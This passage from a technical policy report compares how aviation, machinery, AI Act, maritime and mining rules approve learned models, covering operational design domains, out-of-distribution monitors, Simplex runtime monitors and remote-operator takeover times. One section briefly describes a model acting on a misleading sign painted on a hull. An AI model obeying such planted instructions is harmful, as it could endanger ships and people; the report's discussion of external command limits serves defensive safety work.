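combinations, and 100 images of each would come to more than 1.5 million. Developers can leave out impossible combinations and fill some gaps with simulated images, but they have to justify both decisions. A developer who simply collected a million images on sunny afternoons would fail at this step, before training anything.

The developer then divides the data into three sets: one for training the model, one for comparing versions during development, and one for the final test. The test set must stay separate because a model can score well on images it has already seen without having learned anything useful about runways.

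#### Training and verification

Before training, the developer records the type of network, the training method and the performance the model has to reach. During training, the developer also checks stability, meaning whether slightly different data would produce a model that behaves differently. If two such models give different outputs for wet runways, a good average score is weak evidence that either one is reliable there.

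Verification then asks how well the test result predicts performance in service. For a fixed model and n independent test images, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(|measured error − true error| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

To be 95% confident that the measured error rate is within one percentage point of the true one, the developer needs about 18,400 images. Getting within a tenth of a point takes about 1.8 million. The formula assumes that the images are independent and come from the same conditions as real flights. A minute of video may contain 1,800 frames, but they show nearly the same scene, so they count for little more than one image.

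The developer also needs separate results for each part of the ODD and tests with disturbances such as glare or a dirty lens. Someone independent of the training team should check the data and the learning process. ClassNK's list of documents for the Japanese ships has no separate entry for training data, so the part of EASA's method that covers it would be the most valuable to borrow.

#### The model that actually flies

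The trained model usually needs changes before it can run on an aircraft's computer. Engineers may remove parts of the network or store its numbers with less precision. Suppose the system reports a runway when the model's score exceeds 0.50, and rounding the numbers lowers a score from 0.51 to 0.49. The system then stops reporting that runway, although nobody has retrained the model. EASA therefore distinguishes the trained model from the installed one. The developer has to repeat the tests with the installed model running on the real hardware, and then test it as part of the complete system.

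This distinction would also be useful outside aviation. A ship's camera model may be tested on a large computer ashore, while a smaller version runs on board. A surveyor should ask which version produced the figures in the report.

EASA's concept paper covers only models that are frozen at approval and don't learn in flight. Once the system is in service, a monitor should detect when conditions leave the operational design domain (ODD), and the company responsible for the design collects operational data to check its original safety assessment. Like the ODD checks on a ship, such a monitor can miss unfamiliar objects.

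#### Where EASA's rulemaking stands

EASA published its first formal proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 and opened it for three months of comment. The proposal covers data-driven systems, including supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025). The framework is generic, so EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect it to the rules for particular parts of aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying that this second step will follow the requirements of the EU AI Act. Until that connection is law, an applicant installing a learned system must agree on the method with EASA case by case.

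EASA's first proposal also limits how much authority the software may have. It covers only Level 1 AI, which assists a person, and Level 2, which works with a person as a team. Level 3, where the software acts largely on its own, comes later. An "unmanned bridge" with nobody watching would resemble Level 3. Aviation has the most thorough method for checking a learned model, but EASA has not yet proposed relying on it without a person closely involved.

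### Machinery

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 is binding law and replaces the EU's Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The regulation lets most manufacturers assess their own machines, but six categories of product always need an independent examiner, called a notified body. Two of these categories cover systems "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions, one for safety components sold separately and the other for systems built into a machine.

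A safety function is one whose failure would increase the risk of injury. A camera network that applies the brakes when it detects a person would count, but a learned system that chooses the most fuel-efficient speed probably would not.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving". On a narrow reading, the term covers only systems that keep learning after they leave the factory. A network that was trained once and then frozen would not count, so its maker could approve it without an outside examiner. On a broad reading, the term also covers systems whose behaviour developed through training, even if they no longer change. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, support the broad reading to some extent because they refer to dependence on data and to opacity, and frozen models have both. But "self-evolving" is an odd way to describe something that stays the same. Manufacturers have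 an incentive to prefer the narrow reading, which would exempt almost all the learned software discussed so far from outside examination.

Unlike EASA, the machinery regulation allows a system to keep learning. The manufacturer sets limits on the safety functions as part of the risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. The machine must also stay within its "defined task and movement space". A separate program can easily enforce this for a robot arm behind a fence by limiting the arm's reach. It is much harder to say in advance which changes could be hazardous in a truck whose learned model decides whether a shape in the dust is a person.

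The machinery regulation requires the machine to keep a log of its safety software versions for five years after each is uploaded, and data on safety-related decisions for a year. The MASS Code specifies only 30 days of logged data. The machinery regulation's requirements on training data are thin, however. For an autonomous machine whose safety depends on sensors, the technical file should describe, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limitations and the data, development and testing behind it. EASA asks for more, namely proof that the data cover the ODD. After sale, the manufacturer investigates complaints and national market surveillance authorities can intervene, but no authority continuously monitors the model's performance.

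#### The link to the AI Act

The EU AI Act fills some of these gaps. As adopted in 2024, it treats an AI system as high-risk if the system is a safety component of a listed product, such as machinery, and that product needs outside assessment under its own law. A learned braking system that a notified body must assess under the machinery regulation is therefore also high-risk under the AI Act, and the notified body checks both sets of requirements in a single procedure.

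The Act requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. It also requires the provider to run a monitoring system after sale. Under the narrow reading of "self-evolving", a frozen model that avoids assessment by a notified body may also avoid the Act's data rules.

The Act's requirements do not apply directly to cars, aircraft and marine equipment, but EU bodies have to take those requirements into account when they write rules for each sector. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for its rulemaking, gives this as the first objective.

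The 2024 text set August 2027 as the starting date for products, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed allowing a delay until August 2028. Machinery makers have also pressed for the indirect treatment that cars and aircraft receive. That change would make sense only if the machinery regulation gained its own data requirements.

#### Does it reach mine trucks?

The EU Machinery Regulation applies to driverless mine trucks sold or put into service in the EU. A haul truck built for use inside a mine counts as mobile machinery, because the exclusion for road vehicles covers only those that need approval for public roads. A kit for converting existing trucks, like those at Roy Hill, may also count if it includes a safety component. The regulation has no force in Western Australia, China or Chile, where most large driverless fleets operate. It also excludes ships and the machinery installed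 on seagoing vessels.

The regulation requires autonomous mobile machines to work in an enclosed area with protection around its edge, to carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or both. This choice could decide whether a learned detector needs outside examination. In a fenced area with no people inside, the manufacturer could argue that the fence provides the safety function and the detector only prevents damage. That argument fails if the mine later lets pickups and workers in because the detector is so good. A mine regulator outside Europe could use the same test, under which someone other than the supplier should examine the learned model once a site relies on it to keep people safe.

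### Five sets of rules compared

The table adds the ship and mine rules. The mine entries are for Western Australia.

| Rules | Names machine learning? | Fixed before approval? | Training data | Who watches afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN driving rules | No separate requirements for end-to-end models | In effect yes; significant changes go back to certification | Left largely to the safety case | Manufacturer, reporting to authorities |
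| EASA learning assurance (proposed) | Yes | Yes | Must be complete and representative for the ODD | Company responsible for the design, and EASA |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Yes, if "self-evolving" | No; learning may continue within set limits | Description in the technical file; more if the AI Act applies | Manufacturer and market surveillance authorities |
| MASS Code | No | Not expressly; a major modification may need a survey | "Data sources" should be auditable | Shipowner, with surveys for the flag state |
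| Mine codes | No | No; the mine approves, tests and logs changes | Nothing specific | Mine operator, with inspections |

EASA's method is the only one of the five that clearly assumes a model built for one function. The developer starts with a single task, selects data to suit it and trains the model on those data. With a general-purpose model, most of the training happens before anyone chooses an aviation task. The company that adapts the model could apply learning assurance to the adaptation alone, but it would then have to rely on the final tests to find any faults from the earlier training.

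The machinery regulation makes the weaker assumption that a machine has a defined task. Such a machine could use a general-purpose model as long as something else reliably kept the model to that task. The AI Act also judges a high-risk system by its intended purpose, but it places separate duties on companies that supply general-purpose models.

The UN driving rules and the MASS Code define what the vehicle or ship must do but do not specify where the software must come from. Western Australia's mine codes take much the same approach to the haulage system. A manufacturer could put an adapted chatbot model in a car and seek approval under Regulation No. 185, provided the safety case was good enough. The authority would have to judge that case without an agreed list of the extra evidence such a model needs.

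## Can an operational design domain contain a general-purpose learned model?

An operational design domain (ODD) lets a regulator approve a system for some conditions without approving it for all of them. Under IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, designers list limits based on a risk assessment, such as a maximum wind speed, and test the system within them. In service, a critical system should raise an alert when it leaves its ODD or is about to. Warning in advance is harder because the system has to forecast fog or traffic as well as measure it.

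Listing the permitted operating conditions works well for ordinary equipment because those conditions are the ones that cause failures. The force of wind on a crane grows with the square of the wind speed, so an engineer can calculate the speed at which the crane becomes unsafe and put a slightly lower limit in the manual. Nobody can calculate such a limit for a model that interprets camera images, because its performance depends on fog and darkness but also on whether its training images included anything like the scene in front of it, which no instrument measures.

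### A fishing fleet inside every limit

Suppose a small container ship is crossing open water at night with software keeping the watch. Its ODD has five limits (all the numbers are invented). The Code's model traffic limit leaves the number of ships, X, open, and this applicant has chosen 20.

| Limit | Measured with | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility at least 2 nautical miles | Visibility sensor | 8 nautical miles |
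| Waves up to 3 metres | Motion sensors | 1 metre |
| Wind up to 15 metres per second | Wind gauge | 6 metres per second |
| Inside the approved area | Satellite positioning and chart | 12 nautical miles from the boundary |
| No more than 20 ships within six nautical miles | Radar, AIS and cameras | 12 ships |

The 12 ships are fishing boats towing nets across the route. A trawler should show a green light above a white one, and the developer trained the camera model on many pictures of that pattern. But these crews have also hung strings of blue and violet lamps along their decks, which outshine the official lights. The model's training data included nothing like this, and it labels the boats as pleasure craft with high confidence. The planner therefore treats the water behind them as clear and picks a course close astern of two of them, over their nets.

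No alert sounds, because every reading is well inside its limit, the ship count is correct and no component has failed. The Code's definition of an "unsafe state" fits this case, since it includes a system "exceeding capabilities" in a way that could directly cause an accident. But the Code's example alerts concern limits, failures and fallback states, none of which applies here.

An experienced officer might never have seen such lights either. But a dozen slow boats close together at night are probably fishing, whatever colour their lamps are, and most officers would keep well clear or call them on the radio.

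After an accident in which the model misread a fishing vessel's non-standard lights, the designer could add a limit such as "no fishing vessels with non-standard lights". Something would then have to detect those lights, most likely the same model. Excluding known fishing grounds during the season would be better. Position and date are easy to measure, so this limit could be enforced however badly the model performed. But it would make routes longer, and it would only help with hazards that somebody has thought of and that stay in known places.

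### Listed conditions and actual competence

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) notes that an input can satisfy the ODD and still be unlike the training data, as with the fishing fleet. A model can also fail on an input that closely resembles its training data, or succeed on one that doesn't. The paper therefore distinguishes three types of monitor, which the table applies to the fleet.

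| Monitor | What it checks | Result for the fishing fleet |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | Whether the listed conditions hold | No alarm |
| Out-of-distribution | Whether the input resembles the training data | Alarm, if the lamps make the image different enough |
| Out-of-model-scope | Whether the model's internal signals or outputs suggest an error | Alarm, if the confident wrong answer leaves some trace |

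Dario and colleagues point out that engineers often choose machine learning because they can't fully specify the operating conditions. A regulator who demands a complete ODD for such a system may be asking for a specification that, if it existed, would have made the learned model unnecessary. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) therefore treats "in-ODD" and "in-distribution" as separate requirements on the model's inputs.

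A learned model can have gaps in competence for two reasons, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) illustrates with a rare traffic sign. The training set may contain too few pictures of the sign. Or it may contain enough, but the developer chose the training settings that gave the best overall score, and the model trained with them never learned the sign. An audit of the data would reveal only the first kind of gap.

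Rare vessels pose the same problem. In the satellite images used by *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction* (2026), four classes make up 80% of the vessels, and each of the 33 rarest makes up less than 1%. The test set has 1,596 vessels, so a rare class has about 15 examples at most. Even if a detector found all 15, its true miss rate for that class could be as high as 18% at 95% confidence. The researchers averaged their classification scores over the ten most common classes because the rare ones are hard to measure.

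A detector's performance also depends on the camera's position. *Aerial Maritime Vessel Detection and Identification* (2025) compares a detector trained only on pictures taken from boats with one also trained on aerial pictures. On aerial views, the detector trained only on pictures from boats had lower confidence and sometimes missed boats. An ODD that specifies weather and area but not camera height would not account for this difference.

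A general-purpose model was probably trained on many more kinds of boat than a detector trained on harbour photographs, and it might well recognise the fishing fleet. But the company that adapts the model often doesn't know what the training data contain, which makes it harder to find out which situations the model can handle.

### Recent experiments inside familiar conditions

The most informative recent test is for road vehicles. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) took 4,273 real driving scenes and inserted a walking pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car exactly where the vehicle's front bumper would be 0.5 to 2 seconds later. It then compared the path each model planned with and without the object. Because only the pixels of the object and its shadow changed, any difference between the two paths must come from the object. The scenes, at speeds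 of 5 to 40 km/h, came from datasets that many such models train on, so for the most part only the hazard was unusual.

Of the six models tested, four were built on vision-language models and two on video generators. Four of the six hardly reacted to pedestrians, and seeing one raised their share of safe paths by at most about two percentage points. One model, AutoVLA, shifted its planned path by less than 5 centimetres on average in roughly 35% of the scenes with a walking pedestrian. The two Alpamayo models, trained mainly on Nvidia's driving data, did much better, but even the best result, for a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead, was an unsafe path in 62% of cases. Excluding collisions that hard braking could not have prevented barely changed the size of the improvements.

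Poor image quality does not explain this, because an ordinary object detector found the inserted objects in 99.3% of the front-camera images. The Alpamayo models write out their reasoning before planning a path, and in the vast majority of pedestrian scenes the text mentioned the pedestrian and called for slowing or stopping. But most of the planned paths did not include enough braking. The vision-language models in the Norwegian harbour tests were likewise better at describing a hazard than at choosing a path.

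Further training sometimes made reactions worse. Over three stages of training, a model called ReCogDrive improved from 84.1 to 90.8 on a standard driving benchmark, but the benefit it got from seeing a stationary car, measured at low speeds, fell from 10.4 percentage points to 3.3. An authority that looked only at the benchmark would have preferred the version that reacted least to the stationary car.

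The problem was surprisingly easy to reduce. After the team briefly retrained an earlier version of ReCogDrive on scenes with inserted hazards, the benefit from seeing the hazard rose from 0.5 to 41.4 percentage points, while the benchmark score hardly changed. The retrained model also braked for animals, which its extra training had not included. This is encouraging for developers, but somebody had to design the right test first, and nothing in an ODD would have prompted them to. The experiment is also limited because it scored single planned paths that no car followed, whereas a real car replans several times a second and might brake later.

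Simulations in which the model drives the vehicle show a smaller drop. *BLUE* (2026) reports results from Fail2Drive, a test that includes crossing animals and fully blocked roads. The success rate of the driving model TFv6 fell from 93.3% in ordinary scenarios to 70.7% in unfamiliar ones, and the rate for another model, BevAD, fell from 83.3% to 68.7%.

There is less evidence from the sea. In the harbour tests by Christensen and colleagues, diver flags gave the models the most trouble, but people overboard were also difficult, with 30% of the answers scoring in the worst quarter overall. Both are small in the image. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* explains why small targets are a general problem for detectors. A neural network compresses an image in stages, and a distant boat that covers only a few pixels can disappear in the process. The early stages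 retain the boat, but also waves, reflections, rain and shoreline. An ODD may require two miles of visibility, but that doesn't guarantee that the network can detect a wooden boat at that distance.

### How often do detectors of unfamiliar inputs miss?

If the ODD can't list every unfamiliar scene, a monitor might recognise unfamiliarity directly. Christensen and colleagues adapted one for ships. A vision-language model describes each camera image in a single sentence, and a second model turns the sentence into a list of numbers, **e**. The monitor compares **e** with the lists **e**ᵢ for 1,000 ordinary ship images and calculates

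score = 1 − highest cosine similarity between **e** and any **e**ᵢ.

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The team set the alarm threshold at 0.2375 so that about 5% of the ordinary images would exceed it.

The monitor caught all ten artificial hazards in the test, including a burning dock and floating containers, and gave false alarms on about 4% of 100 ordinary images. With only ten hazards tested, it could still miss up to 26% of such hazards, at 95% confidence. The false alarms are a more immediate problem. The monitor processes an image every one or two seconds, so a 4% rate means 72 to 144 false alarms an hour, though many would belong to the same episode because consecutive images look alike. If one scene in 1,000 is unusual and the monitor catches it, about 40 ordinary scenes will also trigger an alarm. A ship that slowed down each time would be a nuisance,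 and possibly a danger, to the traffic around it.

This monitor might also miss the fishing fleet. If the vision-language model describes the scene as "several small boats ahead at night", the description will omit the unusual lamps, and the monitor will have only an ordinary sentence to compare.

Published scores for other detectors are difficult to convert into a miss rate for a real ship or truck. Researchers often set a detector to catch 95% of hazards and report how many false alarms result, as *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) does for road scenes. That setting misses one hazardous pixel in 20. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) identifies a worse problem in the usual benchmark for unfamiliar objects, which scores how well a monitor flags a detector's wrong predictions. If the detector completely misses an unfamiliar object, such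 as a fishing boat, it makes no prediction for the monitor to flag, and the score does not fall.

*Digital Twin-based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels* (2025) uses learned models to predict when a vessel's own state is about to become abnormal, which would help with the Code's advance alerts. Their accuracy varied with the vessel and the amount of noise in the data, so a good result on one ship may not carry over to another. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) examines using vision-language models to recognise ODD conditions without task-specific training. Such a model could help with conditions that no instrument measures, but it would be a poor safeguard if the same base model also steered the ship.

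A flag state should therefore treat an out-of-distribution detector as a useful extra alarm but give it little credit in the risk assessment. As with a mine truck's obstacle detector, supporting a claim of 99% detection would take about 300 tests without a miss, and even then the tests would provide little evidence about the kinds of hazard they left out.

### Where the machine works and what its model may do

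An operational design domain (ODD) limits where and when a system operates. Those limits are nearly enough to constrain a conventional collision-avoidance program, which can do only one job. A general-purpose model can accept instructions and attempt tasks that no ODD lists. Some researchers want this ability. *RiverVLN* and *Language-Grounded Semantic Target Navigation for Autonomous Surface Vehicles* use language to direct small craft, and *Language2Drive* (2026) tests whether driving models follow their instructions.

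Suppose a crew member types, "Go closer to the boat on the left and see if they need help." The request is reasonable, and the weather, area and traffic are all within limits. But nobody has tested how the model approaches a small boat, which the wash from a container ship could swamp. Instructions might also come from outside the ship. The models in the harbour tests were fairly good at reading keep-out signs, and a model that acts on a genuine sign may also act on a misleading one painted on a hull.

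The MASS Code does limit some actions. A navigation system should stay within the concept of operations, follow the route within a set deviation, and be unable to change the voyage plan without the master's approval. These are good rules, but they need a mechanism to enforce them.

Writing the rules into the model's instructions does not dependably enforce them. Theodoridis and colleagues gave the Alpamayo models reasoning text that the models had not produced for that scene, to test how much the text controlled the path. The text had some effect when the hazard was visible, but even with an explicit instruction to stop immediately, both models still collided in most scenes.

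Software outside the model can enforce a limit much more reliably by accepting only certain commands. On the Norwegian research ferry, the model could output any text, but the software accepted only 16 commands, none of which set a speed above one knot. A misleading sign could have made the model choose the wrong command, but it couldn't have made the ferry exceed that speed or set off for another harbour. Regulators should ask every applicant for the list of commands that the surrounding software accepts. Testers can work through all 16 commands, which is much easier than testing a model that sets the rudder and engine directly.

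### Limits enforced outside the model

Defenders of ODDs have a good reply to most of these criticisms. Many limits work even if nobody knows how the software operates, so they apply equally to software written by an engineer and a model trained on internet data.

| Limit | What enforces it | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Geofence | Satellite positioning, a chart and a separate program | Hazards inside the boundary |
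| Speed cap | Engine or drive controller | Hazards closer than the stopping distance |
| Separated roads | Barriers, entry rules and central permissions | People who must work inside the area |
| Short command list | Software between the model and the steering | A bad choice among permitted commands |
| Runtime monitor | Independent sensors and a simple controller | Hazards the sensors miss, and situations with no simple safe action |

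Even the crudest of these limits can have a large effect. Capping a truck's speed at 20 km/h instead of 40 cuts its stopping distance on a flat, dry road from about 36 metres to about 14, according to the formula in Western Australia's 2026 traffic code. Few improvements to a learned model would do as much, and an inspector can check the cap with a speed gun.

A runtime monitor is the most flexible option because it intervenes only when necessary. Most designs follow the Simplex architecture, which engineers first developed to test new controllers safely on critical systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that is not fully trusted, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. In a mine truck, the learned model would be the high-performance controller, and the safe controller might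 only brake.

The monitor doesn't need to judge whether the model is right. It needs to know only whether the safe controller could still prevent an accident if the model stayed in charge a moment longer. Let v be the truck's speed, Δt the time between checks, τ the brake delay, a the deceleration and m a safety margin. The monitor applies the brakes when the distance to the nearest object in the truck's path is no more than

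D = v(Δt + τ) + v²/(2a) + m.

With v = 10 metres per second, Δt = 0.1 seconds, τ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 metres per second squared and m = 5 metres, D is 36 metres. The monitor does not restrict the model while an obstacle is farther away than this. At 36 metres it applies the brakes, regardless of how the model has classified the object. Such a monitor could catch the kind of emergency-braking failures that Theodoridis and colleagues found, provided that its own sensors detect the obstacle and place it correctly in the truck's path.

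The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the model. If it did so as soon as the distance exceeded 36 metres, the model might accelerate, trigger the brakes again and keep the truck lurching forward. A minimum time in safe mode prevents this but slows the machine. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) reports both effects for a wheeled robot. Its monitor kept the robot within 0.9 metres of its path, as planned, but a waiting time of 12.45 seconds left the safe controller in control for long periods.

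Another approach is a safety filter, which adjusts the model's command instead of rejecting it. The ship planner by Patil and colleagues could serve as one if an engineer used a learned model's choice as the planner's desired velocity. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reports that such filters can introduce chattering, or rapid switching between commands. A ship's heavy steering gear would not withstand much rapid switching.

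*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends runtime enforcement as a practical complement to testing when a learned system cannot be fully verified. This seems clearly right for mine trucks, which can nearly always stop safely.

### When there is no simple safe action

The switching logic requires a safe controller that works from the current position. A ship in the middle of a fishing fleet may not have one. If the boats are one nautical mile apart and each needs half a nautical mile of clearance, their clearance zones touch, leaving no permitted course between them. Patil and colleagues' planner would command a stop, but a large ship travels a long way before it stops and then drifts among boats that are towing nets.

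A monitor also has to account for the movement of other vessels. A ship making 12 knots needs ten minutes to cross a fishing fleet two nautical miles wide. In that time, a fishing boat making 6 knots can travel one nautical mile in any direction. A monitor built without assumptions about the boats' behaviour would have to treat the whole area as possibly occupied. Letting the ship through would require an assumption that the boats will behave reasonably, and predicting their behaviour is part of the difficult job the developer wanted a learned model to do.

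Perception creates a similar difficulty. Dario and colleagues note that a traditional monitor checks a system against an independent source of information, but that complex vision tasks often have no straightforward alternative to a neural network. Radar, for example, can confirm that a boat is there, but not that it is towing a net or that a flag means divers are in the water.

A cautious monitor would therefore have to take over before the ship reached the fleet, while it could still turn away. Jäger and colleagues describe the general trade-off: a Simplex system can give the untrusted controller only as much freedom as the certified reach of its safe controller allows. They propose preparing several safe controllers and choosing between them according to the situation, which in their tests kept a robot safe even when they injected faults. A ship could likewise have one controller for stopping,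 one for turning to starboard and one for going back the way it came. A learned model could then be in charge in more waters, but the monitor would still have to restrict it most in crowded water, where a model with good judgement would be most useful.

Applicants could nevertheless use this reasoning to choose a defensible value for X. A boat at distance r that needs a clearance c blocks an angle of

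2 arcsin(c/r)

from the courses available to the ship. At three nautical miles, with a clearance of half a mile, each boat blocks about 19 degrees. Nine boats cannot block the whole half-circle ahead, but ten could. If the boats are stationary and none is closer than three miles, a limit of nine therefore guarantees that the safe controller has a way out. At a distance of one mile each boat blocks 60 degrees and three are enough to close the half-circle, so a limit on the number of ships within six miles means little without a minimum distance. A real calculation would also have to allow for moving boats and the ship's turning circle.

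The safe controller can allow for nets without recognising them. If it assumes that every small boat may be towing a net and allows a full mile of clearance, each boat at three miles blocks about 39 degrees, and the limit falls from nine boats to four. The imaginary container ship, with 12 boats within six miles, would then have left its ODD well before it reached the nets, however the camera model classified the blue and violet lamps. This requires radar to detect enough of the boats to exceed the limit. Radar may miss small wooden hulls, but a surveyor can test how well it detects them directly.

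Flag states should ask for traffic limits based on the situations that the simple controller can get the ship out of, because a limit based on the learned model's test scores covers only the kinds of scene in the test. Limits based on the controller are stricter and would keep general-purpose models out of busy straits and harbour approaches for now, unless a person is ready to take over in time.

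## Can a remote operator supervise a general-purpose learned model?

To correct a model's mistake, a remote operator must notice it, work out a better course and act while there is still room to manoeuvre. The MASS Code relies heavily on people being able to do this. According to IMO, operating an autonomous ship without any human interaction "has limitations", so the people responsible for it should "always be able and prepared to take over". Staying ready to take over is hard for someone who may have had nothing to do for hours.

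### What the Code requires of people

Under the Code, every autonomous ship should have a human master who is responsible for it in every mode of operation and has the means to intervene. The master should be on board if anyone else is, but can otherwise work at a remote operations centre. Several masters may share a voyage, but only one can be responsible at a time. The Code doesn't limit each master to one ship, so a flag state could apparently accept one person ashore as master of several crewless ships.

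Under the Code, the people who manage the ship should be able to interpret the system's outputs, verify its decisions "as appropriate" and override it. They should also have "ample time" and enough information to understand the situation before they take control. The Code doesn't define "ample time" in minutes, so the phrase is as vague as it is in the COLREGs.

Remote operators should be qualified at least to the level of STCW, the international convention on seafarers' training, with further training in remote operation and in the systems they use. The training clauses don't mention a model's typical errors, so an operator could qualify without ever seeing the model misread a flag or a fishing boat. A flag state could address this omission under another chapter, which has companies consider the "capabilities and limitations" of autonomous functions in their safety management systems.

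The operator should be able to override the navigation system immediately, using a simple control that works independently of that system. A joystick connected directly to the steering would qualify, but a chat window in which the operator types "turn to starboard" would not, because the model would still have to interpret the instruction.

Independence matters just as much for the operator's display. If the screen ashore shows only the boats the ship's model detected, the operator has no reason to override the system for a boat it missed. The override clause covers controls but not displays, so a flag state should also insist on unprocessed radar and camera images. These need far more bandwidth than a list of detected boats. When the connection is weak, the Code gives some data priority over the rest, and the company should make sure that the unprocessed images aren't the first to be dropped.

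For a centre with several ships, the Code requires a manning document for each ship and a watchkeeping plan approved by every flag state involved. Adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may mean reviewing the assumptions behind the approval. The Code sets no maximum number of ships per operator, and Norway has been working out by experiment, one vessel at a time, how many an operator can supervise.

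### What mine controllers do instead

Mine rules require much less of controllers than ship rules require of remote operators. In Western Australia, the company running the mine judges whether its controllers are competent, and no international certificate sets a minimum. A ship's remote operator must be able to navigate the ship, whereas a mine controller mainly needs to stop trucks and decide when they can move again.

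A learned model could cause trouble when a controller has to decide whether to release a stopped truck. Suppose a truck stops in a dust cloud and the model labels the obstacle as "dust". Reaction time isn't a problem, because the controller can take as long as necessary, but they may trust the label and release the truck without looking further. A mine could require the controller to check an unprocessed camera image or send someone to look from a safe distance. That would reduce production somewhat, and a mine with many false stops would be under pressure to drop the rule.

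### How much time is there?

Two ships heading straight towards each other, both at 12 knots, close at 24 knots. They meet in 15 minutes if they start six nautical miles apart, and in five minutes if they start two nautical miles apart. A haul truck at 50 km/h covers about 139 metres in ten seconds.

This difference comes from how far away a danger is when it is first detected. Radar can detect a large ship many miles off, while a pickup may emerge from behind a stockpile a few dozen metres in front of a truck. Speed doesn't explain the difference, since 24 knots is about 44 km/h, slightly slower than the truck. By the stopping formula in Western Australia's traffic code, a truck at 50 km/h on a flat, dry road needs about 28 metres to stop if it brakes automatically after half a second, and about 160 metres if it waits ten seconds for a remote operator to press a button. Mines therefore rely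 on automatic stops, and improving the control room is unlikely to change that.

Ships can rely more on people, but how much more depends on how quickly a person can take over. Christensen and colleagues cite early experiments on highly automated inland vessels suggesting that takeovers could be expected to last more than 20 seconds, even in simplified scenarios. Someone who isn't already at the controls needs much longer. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 47 master mariners about being called to the bridge by a junior officer. Like an operator taking over from software, the captain hasn't been controlling the ship before the call. The captains estimated that in an emergency they needed 2.9 minutes on average to reach the bridge and understand the situation. Nine estimated five minutes, and the longest estimate was ten. More experienced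 captains didn't report being any faster.

These estimates come from memory, and people may well remember being quicker than they were, but they are good enough for a rough time budget. The table assumes the head-on meeting above and that the ship should begin its turn by the time the vessels are two miles apart.

| Distance apart when the alert sounds | Time until 2 miles apart | Left if takeover needs 3 minutes | Left if takeover needs 5 minutes |
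|---|---|---|---|
| 6 nautical miles | 10 minutes | 7 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 4 nautical miles | 5 minutes | 2 minutes | None |
| 3 nautical miles | 2.5 minutes | Too late | Too late |

An alert at six miles leaves a comfortable margin, but there is none if the alert comes at three miles. An operator already at the console ashore should respond faster than a captain who has to get out of bed. But that advantage quickly disappears with small boats. If a ship making 12 knots first detects a drifting wooden boat half a mile ahead, it will reach the boat in two and a half minutes, and it needs part of that time to turn.

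Operators ashore also need a working connection. MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute, studied remote navigation on inland waterways and concluded that it was not yet feasible without significant safeguards. Its main worry was a total loss of the data connection. Unless the vessel has a reliable fallback, such as an autonomous mode that can hold a safe position or track, MARIN wants a competent operator to stay in the wheelhouse.

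The remote operator is there to catch the learned model's mistakes, so relying on the same model when the connection to the operator fails could easily become circular. If the connection fails while the ship is approaching the fishing fleet described earlier, no one can correct the model's error. The fallback for a lost connection should therefore be a simple controller that, like the runtime monitors already discussed, doesn't depend on the model's assessment of the situation.

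### Experiments with remote operators

*Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) reports the most useful experiment. In a simulator at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, 16 licensed navigators and 16 people who regularly played video games supervised a virtual copy of milliAmpere2, a small passenger ferry that crosses a 100-metre canal in Trondheim.

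The danger in the test was a realistic one. The ferry detected an approaching boat and correctly stopped to let it pass, but stopping put the ferry in the path of a second boat. If the participant didn't take over, the second boat hit it. The researchers varied several conditions:

| Condition | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Time available to take over | 60 seconds | 20 seconds |
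| Workload | One ferry, fewer than 10 other boats | Three ferries, 15 other boats |
| Warning | The system requests a takeover | No request |
| Monitoring beforehand | 5 minutes | 30 minutes |

Ten sessions ended in a collision before the participant took over, and three more ended in a collision after the takeover. The time available had the largest effect on takeovers, followed by workload and the warning. In a statistical model built from the results, the probability of a failed takeover was 0.31 with the heavier workload. *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) reports similar findings, apparently from the same experiment, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

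A failure rate near one in three doesn't transfer directly to cargo ships, because the participants had at most a minute and a container ship's operator in open water would usually have several. The heavier workload added both ferries and traffic, so the experiment can't show how much of the difficulty came from watching three vessels.

In other respects the test was probably too easy. The researchers required participants to keep watching the screens and made sure they could see and hear any takeover request, so the test left out operators who had stopped paying attention. Thirty minutes of monitoring had only minor effects on performance, according to Veitch and colleagues, but a watch at sea typically lasts four hours. A test that long would be expensive, which may be why nobody seems to want to run one, but it would be more useful to a flag state than another half-hour study.

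The gamers did about as well as the navigators. That counts somewhat against the Code's requirement that remote operators be qualified like seafarers, but I would not abandon the requirement on this evidence.

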